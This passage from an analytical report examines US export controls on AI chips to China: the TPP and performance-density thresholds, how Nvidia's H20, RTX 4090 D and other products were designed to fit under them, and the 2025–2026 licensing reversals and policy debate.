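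They also predicted that Nvidia could not get around the rule, even with an entirely new design, and would have to return roughly to the level of the V100. That prediction was close for peak arithmetic performance. A chip with a die larger than 750 square millimetres can stay out of both tiers with a TPP just under 2,400, which is 20% above the V100's. A higher TPP requires a performance density below 1.6, which means more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. Current lithography machines can't print a single die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so a chip would need at least two dies for a TPP of 2,400 and four for one just under 4,800.

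The prediction left out memory and the links between chips, which the thresholds do not measure. Nvidia's H20, announced soon afterwards, combined a TPP just under 2,400 with fast memory.

A designer can also lower density by adding silicon that does no arithmetic, because the rule's technical note excludes only planar dies and counts "all die area" of the others. Patel and colleagues thought the rule accounted for blank silicon, so that adding it wouldn't work. The A30, for example, has the same 826-square-millimetre die as the A100, but with roughly half of the arithmetic units switched off. The area of the unused units still counts, so the A30's density is 3.2, compared with 6.0 for the A100.

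Extra silicon is expensive because a foundry fits fewer large dies on each wafer (the round slice of silicon they are cut from) and loses a larger share of them to flaws. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that if flaws are evenly spread, the share of working dies falls exponentially as their area grows. It thinks this is probably why Huawei's Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 each in the 910C. Huawei expects to rely more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's.

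Suppose a design has a TPP of 2,000 and wafers have on average one fatal flaw per 1,000 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 235 dies of 300 square millimetres each, ignoring the edges, and about 174 of these will work. To fall outside both tiers, each die must be slightly larger than 625 square millimetres. The wafer then has room for 113 dies, of which about 60 will work, so each working chip uses nearly three times as much silicon. If the added area is blank, flaws there do no harm, and about 84 will work.

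Tripling the silicon less than triples the price of the finished product, because that price also covers memory, packaging and a large profit margin. The designer can also use the extra area for cache, which doesn't raise TPP but can make the chip faster in real use. The extra cost is a deterrent, but a company with a captive market and high margins might well accept it.

### Peak speed and real speed

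TPP is calculated as if a chip's arithmetic units always had data to work on. In practice they often sit idle until data arrives, so two chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in useful speed.

The L40S has a TPP 17% higher than the A100's, but its memory bandwidth is only 864 gigabytes per second, against about 2,000 for the larger-memory version of the A100. Patel and colleagues harshly criticised the L40S, saying that selling it took advantage of buyers who looked at the headline arithmetic speed and expected A100 performance. The 2023 rule makes a similar comparison by using TPP to rank the two chips.

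Nvidia's H200 presents the opposite problem, because it is better than the H100 at running finished models but has the same TPP and density. IFP explains that the two chips have the same processor die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory instead of five. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each occupies 70 gigabytes, all of which the chip has to read to write one token for a single user. The H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second allows at most 48 tokens per second, while the H200's 4,800 allows at most 69, over 40% more.

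BIS added a separate control on high-bandwidth memory in 2024, but it applies to the memory chips themselves. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it does not cover an AI chip with such memory already in its package, and whether that chip is controlled still depends on its TPP and performance density. They also found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.4 years, but their memory bandwidth only about every 3.3 years. As this gap grows, memory bandwidth will limit the speed of more programs, and TPP will be a poorer guide to how fast a chip runs them.

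Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, tested how much room the limits leave chip designers. They explored a large range of compliant designs and compared the best with an existing kind of restricted chip. They looked at two stages of running a language model. In prefill, the chip processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, it writes the answer and depends mainly on memory.

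The best compliant designs were 4% faster than the baseline at prefill and 27% faster at decoding. This fits the thresholds' focus on arithmetic, which limits prefill fairly well but leaves room to improve decoding, where memory matters more. However, the study covers only running models, and BIS chose its thresholds mainly with training in mind, where arithmetic matters more. The 27% gain is also small compared with the gap in arithmetic performance between the H100 and the best uncontrolled chips.

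Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding limits on a chip's internal architecture to the existing measures. Under a good measure, chips with similar scores should have similar real speeds. When Ning and Wentzlaff combined performance figures with architectural features, the spread of real performance among designs with similar scores was up to 42.4 times narrower than with theoretical arithmetic speed alone. They also argue that such limits could separate gaming chips from data-centre chips by their design rather than their marketing.

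This is the most promising technical criticism because it comes with a replacement. But an exporter can calculate peak figures before a sale without running any software, which might not be true of a better predictor of speed. Measured speed depends on the program and on how well engineers have tuned it, so two honest testers could get different results for the same chip. Architectural limits would avoid that problem, but exporters would need to know much more about a chip's insides than its die area, and designers would start working around the limits as soon as BIS published them.

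Despite its faults, the test has limited how powerful a chip Nvidia can sell abroad. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, Nvidia's most powerful chip by TPP, with the best chip that each set of limits would allow abroad. The B300's TPP was 3.54 times that of the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the best chip allowed under the later thresholds before the US agreed to H200 sales in December 2025.

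The comparison probably understates the effect of the change because it includes only chips that Nvidia made, and the best of those under the 2022 limits is the H800. If those limits had stayed in force, Nvidia could have sold China a version of the B300 with slower links between chips but the same computing performance.

### Where 5.92 comes from

Unlike the other thresholds, which are round numbers, 5.92 looks like the result of a calculation. BIS explained why it wanted a density threshold but not how it chose this number. It said only that it had worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, on revising the parameters of 3A090.

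The most likely reference point for the threshold is the A100, whose density of 6.04 is 2% above it. If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, the resulting chip would have had a TPP of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres. Its density would still be 6.04, so it would fall in the stricter tier. The threshold therefore covers smaller chips that match the A100's density, down to a TPP of 1,600, as BIS said it intended.

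BIS may instead have calculated how dense a very large chip would be at the main threshold and applied that density to smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 would measure 811 square millimetres, close to the H100's 814 and not far from the largest die a foundry can print. Both explanations fit the number, but without a published derivation it is unclear whether BIS used either.

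## The H20, L20 and L2: chips designed to fit under the new limits

Nvidia had three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, ready before the 2023 rule took effect. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on 9 November 2023 that Nvidia had samples and planned to start mass production within a month. All three chips fell outside both tiers of 3A090, so Nvidia could sell them to ordinary commercial buyers in China without a licence. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis said they were surprised, because they had believed that BIS had closed every conceivable loophole.

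### How each chip stays outside 3A090

Nvidia started from designs it already sold elsewhere. The H20 uses the H100's processor die, the L20 uses the L40's and the L2 uses the L4's. Nvidia cut each chip's arithmetic speed but left the die the same size. The speeds below are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second and exclude the speedup from skipping zeros.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
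|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | 864 |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | 300 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 |

Nvidia had to keep the H20's TPP below 2,400, where the lighter tier of controls begins for a chip of its density. Another 1.4% of arithmetic speed would have brought the chip under those controls. The tier's density limit of 3.2 was less restrictive and would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600 on a die that large.

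The L20 has a smaller die, so performance density is the tighter limit. Its density would reach 3.2 at a TPP of 1,949, and the chip's TPP is 1,912.

The L2's die is so small that keeping its performance density below 3.2 would have limited its TPP to 944, less than half the L4's. Nvidia instead kept the TPP just under 1600, the threshold below which performance density does not matter. The L2 is therefore uncontrolled, even though its performance density is higher than that of the L40, which is in the lighter tier.

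Designing chips to fit under a published limit is legal, and Nvidia had already done so with the A800 and H800. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and it still enabled AI, she would control it the very next day. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, 16 months after her warning.

Nvidia gave the H20 85% less computing power than the H100 but more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 80, and the H20 reads that memory 19% faster. Its NVLink connections run at the full 900 GB/s because BIS had dropped the limit that led Nvidia to slow them on the H800.

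### Reading the question and writing the answer

The H20 is strong at decoding, when a model writes its answer, and weak at prefill, when the model processes the question. In prefill, all the question's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory and use it on every token before fetching the next. Each weight is used in two operations per token, so a long question requires a lot of arithmetic for each weight fetched.

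In decoding, the model can't start on a token until it has generated the previous one. For a single user, the chip therefore does only two operations with each weight it fetches, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, which take up 70 gigabytes, might receive a 2,000-token question and generate a 500-token answer. Prefill would take 2 × 70 billion × 2,000 operations, or 280 trillion. At peak speed, the H100 needs 0.14 seconds for this and the H20 needs 0.95 seconds.

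For each token of the answer, the H100 takes 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or 20.9 milliseconds, to read the weights. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds. The H20's arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond per token, so even its reduced arithmetic units are idle about 97% of the time.

| Phase | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | 0.14 s | 0.95 s |
| Writing the answer | 10.45 s | 8.75 s |
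| Total | 10.59 s | 9.70 s |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, but Patel and colleagues estimated that it would run language models over 20% faster, slightly more than its advantage in memory bandwidth alone would give.

However, a single user is the best case for the H20. Operators normally serve many users at once, and the chip can then read the weights once and apply them to a token for each user. Each additional user adds arithmetic but no more reading of weights. On the H20, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 37 users, and the chip can't produce more than about 2,100 tokens per second in total. The H100 doesn't reach that point until about 295 users, when it produces about 14,000 tokens per second.

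However, few operators could fit 295 long conversations on one H100, because the chip also has to store a record of each conversation, which it reads for every new token. Suppose each record takes 1.25 gigabytes. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for eight conversations, while the H20 has 26, enough for 20. Both chips then take about 24 milliseconds to produce one token for every conversation, which yields 20 tokens on the H20 and eight on the H100.

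Operators can free memory on each chip by dividing the model among several, and the H100 would regain its lead with many short conversations. So the H20 is strong for long conversations and weak for large batches of short ones, a difference that TPP doesn't measure. Operators can also do prefill on chips with fast arithmetic and decoding on H20s.

### What the H20 means for a rule about training

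BIS set its thresholds with training in mind. In training, as in prefill, the chip applies each weight to many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed tends to limit performance. A company would need 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100.

The real gap is probably smaller. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: two to run the model forward and four to work out how to change the weights. On that basis, DeepSeek's figures for the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3 imply that each H800 averaged about 343 trillion operations per second, only 17% of its peak.

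That average is more than an H20 can do at its peak. But the H20's memory and links are very fast relative to its arithmetic speed, so it should spend less time waiting for data. If it ran at 60% of its peak, 2,048 H20s would have taken about three and a half months to finish a stage that took the H800s just under two. That is a serious handicap for a company racing to train the largest models, but a much smaller one than one would expect from the TPP figures.

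The H20 was a tolerable result for BIS if its only aim was to prevent training, because Chinese companies could buy an American chip that was good at running models but poor at training them. The distinction between the two activities has since become less clear. Developers now train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the successful ones. Writing those attempts is decoding, so the H20's memory is useful in training too. Reasoning models also write long workings before they answer, so running them takes more computation.

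The military and surveillance uses that worried BIS in 2023 also depend on running trained models. The rule always had a gap because it allowed a chip that rivals the H100 at that task, and BIS could have closed the gap only by measuring memory as well as arithmetic performance.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

The H20 sold well. SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million of them in 2024 at $12,000 to $13,000 each, according to the Financial Times. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth before the government intervened.

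On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, Hong Kong or Macau, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). The requirement had no end date and extended to other chips with equivalent memory and interconnect bandwidth. *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, lists the other arms-embargoed countries, and companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, as also covered.

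BIS notified chipmakers directly and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. The new limits became public through a Financial Times report about Intel, which had told Chinese clients when its chips would need a licence. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* gave them as follows, with any one enough to trigger the requirement:

- **Memory bandwidth** of 1,400 GB/s or more.
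- **Input and output bandwidth**, meaning the links to other chips and to the server, of 1,100 GB/s or more.
- **The two added together** coming to 1,700 GB/s or more.

The H20's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the memory bandwidth limit. Its links would not have triggered the requirement on their own, because NVLink's 900 GB/s and the server connection's 128 GB/s total 1,028 GB/s. The L20 and L2 have much slower memory and no NVLink, so they stay below all three limits. The combined limit covers chips that fall just under both separate limits.

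According to TrendForce, the US government wanted to keep H20s out of Chinese supercomputers, but some Chinese cloud companies might still get them for general AI work. The H20 is poorly suited to traditional supercomputers because scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic. It performs only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against 34 trillion or more for the H100. But US regulations also count a system as a supercomputer if it can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second within a set volume. At 44 trillion each, about 4,500 H20s would qualify, and a large AI cluster easily has that many. BIS could therefore use the supercomputer rules to restrict the H20, even though 3A090 didn't cover it.

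Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for stock it couldn't sell and components it had promised to buy, but the charge came to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also couldn't ship another $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter. A Bloomberg report relayed by TrendForce suggested that the company could lose $14 billion to $18 billion in annual revenue.

Nvidia soon designed a chip to fit the new limits. Reuters reported in 2025 that the RTX 6000D, made for China with the cheaper kind of memory used in graphics cards, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, which is 2 GB/s below the limit.

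### The reversal and the 15% share

The restriction on the H20 lasted three months. In July 2025 the government assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China, down from the 20% he had first asked for.

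The legal basis for this was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers, forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The arrangement raised very little money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 15% of which would be $7.5 million.

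### The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has better memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for such chips but replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which BIS weighs each application with no stated presumption for or against approval.

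To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is the type of memory AI chips use, and the total includes the stacks inside the chip's package and any memory chips outside it. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS may well have set the TPP limit to admit it. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, far exceeds both limits.

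The applicant also has to meet a series of conditions:

- **Supply:** the exports must not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- **Volume:** the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.
- **Users:** the buyer can't be a military or intelligence user, and has to screen anyone who rents the chips remotely. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
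- **Testing:** before each shipment leaves the United States, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale checks the chips' specifications, normally on a sample.

The volume condition also discourages companies from designing another chip specially for China, because the permitted volume is half of American sales and such a chip would have none. BIS added that only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule could qualify.

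Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and an application to ship it directly from there to China still faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them and the laboratory has to test them. Taking its share as an import duty lets the government avoid the most obvious legal objection to the 15% arrangement.

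Some of the conditions will be hard to enforce. A company can document its American sales, but it must partly guess whether TSMC would otherwise have used a production slot for an American customer. The exporter depends on its Chinese customer for the list of remote users. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, and it expected about 100 more applications a year.

The January rule fits poorly with the restriction on the H20 nine months earlier. The H20 was good at running models but poor at training them. The H200 is better at both, and its greatest advantage over the H20 is in processing power, which the 2023 rule had tried to withhold.

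### What BIS licensed and what reached China

H200 sales to China began slowly. On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any of the chips there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

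BIS does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Beijing was holding back, deciding case by case which companies could import H200s. It let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland.

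On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) put the approved total at 879,868, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Defense Department lists both as Chinese military companies, although it added some of the approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some sales.

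Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. Two of those sources said another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, awaiting import approval from Beijing.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $27,000 each, the price Reuters gave at the end of 2025, that would pay for roughly 89,000 H200s. A stock of 600,000 would have cost over $16 billion, and Kessler had said in July that hardly any had reached Hong Kong. Either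 the sources overstated the stock or Nvidia recorded most of the sales elsewhere. Nvidia did not comment on the report. The deliveries of about 10,000 per company fit the accounts much better.

Kress also said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, noted that the company had left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. At the end of 2026, Chinese companies can in principle get an H200 under licence, but Nvidia isn't supplying them and the Chinese government isn't letting large shipments in.

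### The case for selling limited chips

Supporters of sales argue that China will build its AI industry with or without American chips, and that the United States is better off if it uses American ones. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and moving it to another is slow and expensive. If Chinese developers switch from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, Huawei gains more users to find its faults and more revenue to spend on its next design, and may later compete with Nvidia in other countries.

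Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He said the controls had cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near-monopoly to almost nothing, as BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported.

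White House officials reportedly had another reason for allowing H200 sales. They had concluded that Huawei's large CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses much newer chips than the H200. They also considered how many chips Huawei could produce. If Huawei can already supply comparable systems in quantity, refusing to sell the H200 costs Nvidia revenue and denies China very little.

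The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged that assessment in a letter to Lutnick. The comparison does make Huawei look stronger than it is, because CloudMatrix combines 384 processors and NVL72 only 72, which means Huawei needs more than five of its chips for each of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system also uses about four times as much power. China can probably supply the electricity, but it is much less clear that Huawei can make enough chips.

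### The case against

Opponents say that computing power is what Chinese AI companies lack most, and that every chip sold reduces the shortage. At a hearing in January 2026, witnesses and members of Congress doubted that China was about to overtake the United States but warned that more American chips would help both its AI companies and its military (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, had already introduced a bill that would require Congress to be notified of sales of chips at least as capable as the H20 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025). The committee approved one of his chip export bills by 42 votes to 2, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

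The figures on Chinese production support the opponents. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. The two estimates for 2025 differ, but even the higher one, about 300,000, is far below the 879,868 chips that BIS approved. A 910C has about four fifths of the H200's TPP. If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be nearly twice that of Huawei's planned 910C production for 2026. Some were probably weaker models, which would lower the ratio.

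The disagreement depends largely on whether demand or manufacturing capacity limits Huawei's chip sales. If demand is the limit, each Nvidia chip sold in China displaces a Huawei chip and slows Huawei down. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, each Nvidia chip adds to China's total supply.

In 2026 the situation in China looks much more like a chip shortage. AsiaOne reported that sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they had a ready domestic substitute. The supporters' argument may still hold in the longer term, since a company that cannot get Nvidia chips has a strong reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, and may not switch back.

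Beijing's policy weakens that longer-term argument, though. In July 2026, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese chips for running models, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne summarised. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000. Under this policy, China uses American chips where its own are weakest and reserves the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. The think tank FDD (2026) argued that relieving the shortage this way gives China time to complete its move to domestic chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, likewise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

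Selling chips to a country can't make it dependent on them if its government decides how many to let in and what companies may use them for. On the evidence so far, H200 sales would have given China useful computing power without doing much to slow Huawei. The case for selling weaker chips is better, because they are less useful for training and compete more directly with Huawei's chips.

Nvidia's latest export-compliant product, the RTX PRO 5500, will test that case. It is a card for professional workstations, but Chinese companies want it mainly for running models, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. They showed little interest in the similar RTX 6000D a year earlier, when they still hoped Washington would allow something better. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the new cards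 at about $11,400 each, and orders from all Chinese customers had passed 6 million.

Most of those orders will probably go unfilled because Nvidia lacks the manufacturing capacity, although no American export rule limits how many of the cards China can buy. One source told Reuters that Nvidia can make at most 3 million of them worldwide in 2027, and another said buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Nvidia is expected to use much of its capacity at TSMC for Rubin, its next generation of data-centre chips.

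## The RTX 4090 and the 25-day notification procedure

Chinese companies were using Nvidia cards from outside its data-centre range for AI long before they ordered the RTX PRO 5500. In late 2023 they wanted the RTX 4090, a desktop gaming card, and TechPowerUp reported that they had bought up all the stock for AI work.

The 2022 rule didn't cover the RTX 4090 because the card's interconnect was too slow. The 2023 revision dropped the interconnect speed test, and the card's TPP exceeds the main threshold by about 10%. Under licence exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), an exporter can still send the card to China without a licence if it notifies BIS at least 25 days ahead and BIS doesn't object. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* therefore overstated the restriction by calling it a ban.

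### Applying the test to a gaming card

The RTX 4090 has 512 tensor cores, the units that multiply tables of numbers, and they run at up to 2.52 billion cycles per second, according to 3DTested. In each cycle a tensor core can complete 128 multiply-accumulate computations on 16-bit numbers. The chip therefore completes 165.15 trillion of them per second, and the formula gives:

**TPP = 2 × 165.15 × 16 = 5,285**

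3DTested's own figure is 5,286, and rounding probably explains the difference.

The RTX 4090 is worse at training than its TPP suggests. Developers often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total at 32 bits so that small errors don't build up. Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed in this mode, while the A100 doesn't slow down. So although the RTX 4090's TPP is 6% higher than the A100's, it does this arithmetic only about half as fast. It also has no NVLink and only 24 gigabytes of memory. It is much better at running models that fit in that memory, which it reads at 1,008 GB/s, faster than the L40S reads its own.

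Note 2 to ECCN 3A090 excludes most gaming cards. It covers chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres and have a TPP below 4800. The RTX 4090 meets the first condition but not the second, so it stays in the stricter tier, although it is eligible for NAC.

Nvidia uses one chip design for the RTX 4090 and at least four other products, and the 2023 rule treated them in very different ways:

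| Product | TPP | For data centres? | Position under 3A090 | Sale to an ordinary buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20 | 1,912 | Yes | Outside both tiers | No licence |
| L40 | 2,896 | Yes | 3A090.b | Notice to BIS |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | No | Outside, under Note 2 | No licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | No | 3A090.a | Notice to BIS |
| L40S | 5,864 | Yes | 3A090.a | Licence, with a presumption of denial |

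The RTX 4090 D, a version for China, has a TPP over 60% higher than the L40's, but only the L40 needs a notice, because the requirement depends on what Nvidia made each product for. The L40 has twice the memory and fits easily into a server, which are reasons to treat it as the greater concern, but 3A090 doesn't measure either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that Note 2 should keep the entry from covering more and more chips outside data centres, but a fixed TPP limit of 4800 can only delay this. The RTX 5090, which replaced the RTX 4090 in 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, and ordinary gaming cards will also pass the limit if they keep improving.

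### Cards made for China

Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D on 28 December 2023, six weeks after the rule took effect. Jon Peddie Research gave its price as 12,999 yuan, about $1,828, which was also the RTX 4090's list price in China.

According to Wccftech, the new card has 14,592 of the general-purpose processing units that Nvidia calls CUDA cores and a top speed of 2,520 MHz. The RTX 4090 has 16,384 and the same top speed. Nvidia groups these units into identical blocks that also contain the tensor cores, so switching off blocks reduces both in proportion. The TPP falls to 5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384, or 4,707, which is 2% below the limit. The card would still have been legal with two more blocks switched on, at 4,789.

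TPP also depends on clock speed. The RTX 4090 D would reach 4800 at about 2,570 MHz, 50 MHz above its official maximum. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official* reported that Nvidia restricted overclocking, even on the versions that other manufacturers sell. The small margin is probably the reason. BIS goes by the highest speed a manufacturer claims, so a company that advertised a slightly faster version could have brought its own card under the controls.

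The cut made little difference to users. The Chinese site Expreview tested the card and found it 5% slower than the original in games and about 10% slower in AI work, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's made-for-China RTX 4090D is only 5% slower in gaming performance*. Jon Peddie Research pointed out that a data centre could compensate by buying 12% more cards.

BIS added performance density to the rule to prevent that workaround, but Note 2 exempts gaming cards from the density test as long as their TPP stays below 4800. The RTX 4090 D has a density of about 7.7, higher than the A100's, and would fall in the stricter tier if Nvidia sold it for data centres. The exemption makes some sense because gaming cards are hard to combine for training, but that difficulty matters much less to a company that wants many cards to run small models.

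Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090 D of January 2025 kept most of the RTX 5090's specifications but had slower AI arithmetic, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reported. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090 and 2,375 trillion for the D version, both with 4-bit numbers and with the speedup from skipping zeros. Halving the second figure to remove that speedup and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 4,750, 1% under the limit. (Tom's Hardware's headline put the cut at almost 23%, but on these figures it was 29%, and a 23% cut would have left the card above 4800.)

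This time Nvidia didn't have to switch off any CUDA cores, so gamers lost very little with the RTX 5090 D. But the card kept the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, well above the 1,400 GB/s at which the government began to require licences in April 2025. That August Nvidia released a second version with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

### What "designed or marketed" means

The 2023 rule does not define "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Either design or marketing for data centres is enough to disqualify a chip from Note 2, so a maker can't exempt a data-centre chip by advertising it to gamers. How the buyer uses the chip doesn't affect its classification. An RTX 4090 D remains outside 3A090 even if a Chinese company puts thousands of them in a data centre, although a military buyer or a supercomputer project could trigger other controls.

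The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* asks exporters for a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designs and markets the product, and in particular whether it is for data centres or consumers. The maker's own description is therefore important evidence. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) presents its GeForce cards, which include the RTX 4090, as products for gaming on desktop and laptop computers, and reports their sales separately from those of the company's data-centre business. The licence for NVIDIA's GeForce software also forbids most use in data centres.

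"Designed" is harder to interpret. 3A090 classifies integrated circuits, and the RTX 4090 and L40S use the same circuit design. Nvidia says in its report that it serves its different markets with "a unified underlying architecture". If "designed" refers to the silicon, Nvidia arguably designed the RTX 4090's chip for data centres too. If it refers to the finished product, the cooling, memory and connectors clearly show that the card was designed for desktop computers. BIS seems to accept the second reading, since Nvidia has sold the RTX 4090 D openly in China as an uncontrolled card.

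The phrase also leaves several ordinary cases open:

- **Resellers:** a workshop might fit a gaming chip to a slimmer board with a server-style cooler and advertise it to data centres. Note 2 doesn't specify whose marketing counts.
- **Cloud gaming:** companies that stream games run them on graphics chips in data centres. Nothing in the phrase limits it to AI, so a chip made for this would presumably lose the exclusion.
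- **Workstations:** NVIDIA's report links demand for its workstation chips to companies that run AI on their own premises. The line between a room full of workstations and a small data centre is unclear.

Millions of orders may depend on how the rule treats workstation cards. If the RTX PRO 5500's TPP and density fall within either tier, Nvidia can sell it freely in China only because it is a workstation card. If they fall outside both tiers, Note 2 doesn't affect the card.

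BIS recognised the problem in 2023 and asked for comments on how to define such chips more precisely. The exception, Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, still uses the phrase without defining it. Ning and Wentzlaff's proposal to distinguish gaming chips from data-centre chips by internal architecture would at least give BIS a measurable criterion.

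### How an exporter uses NAC

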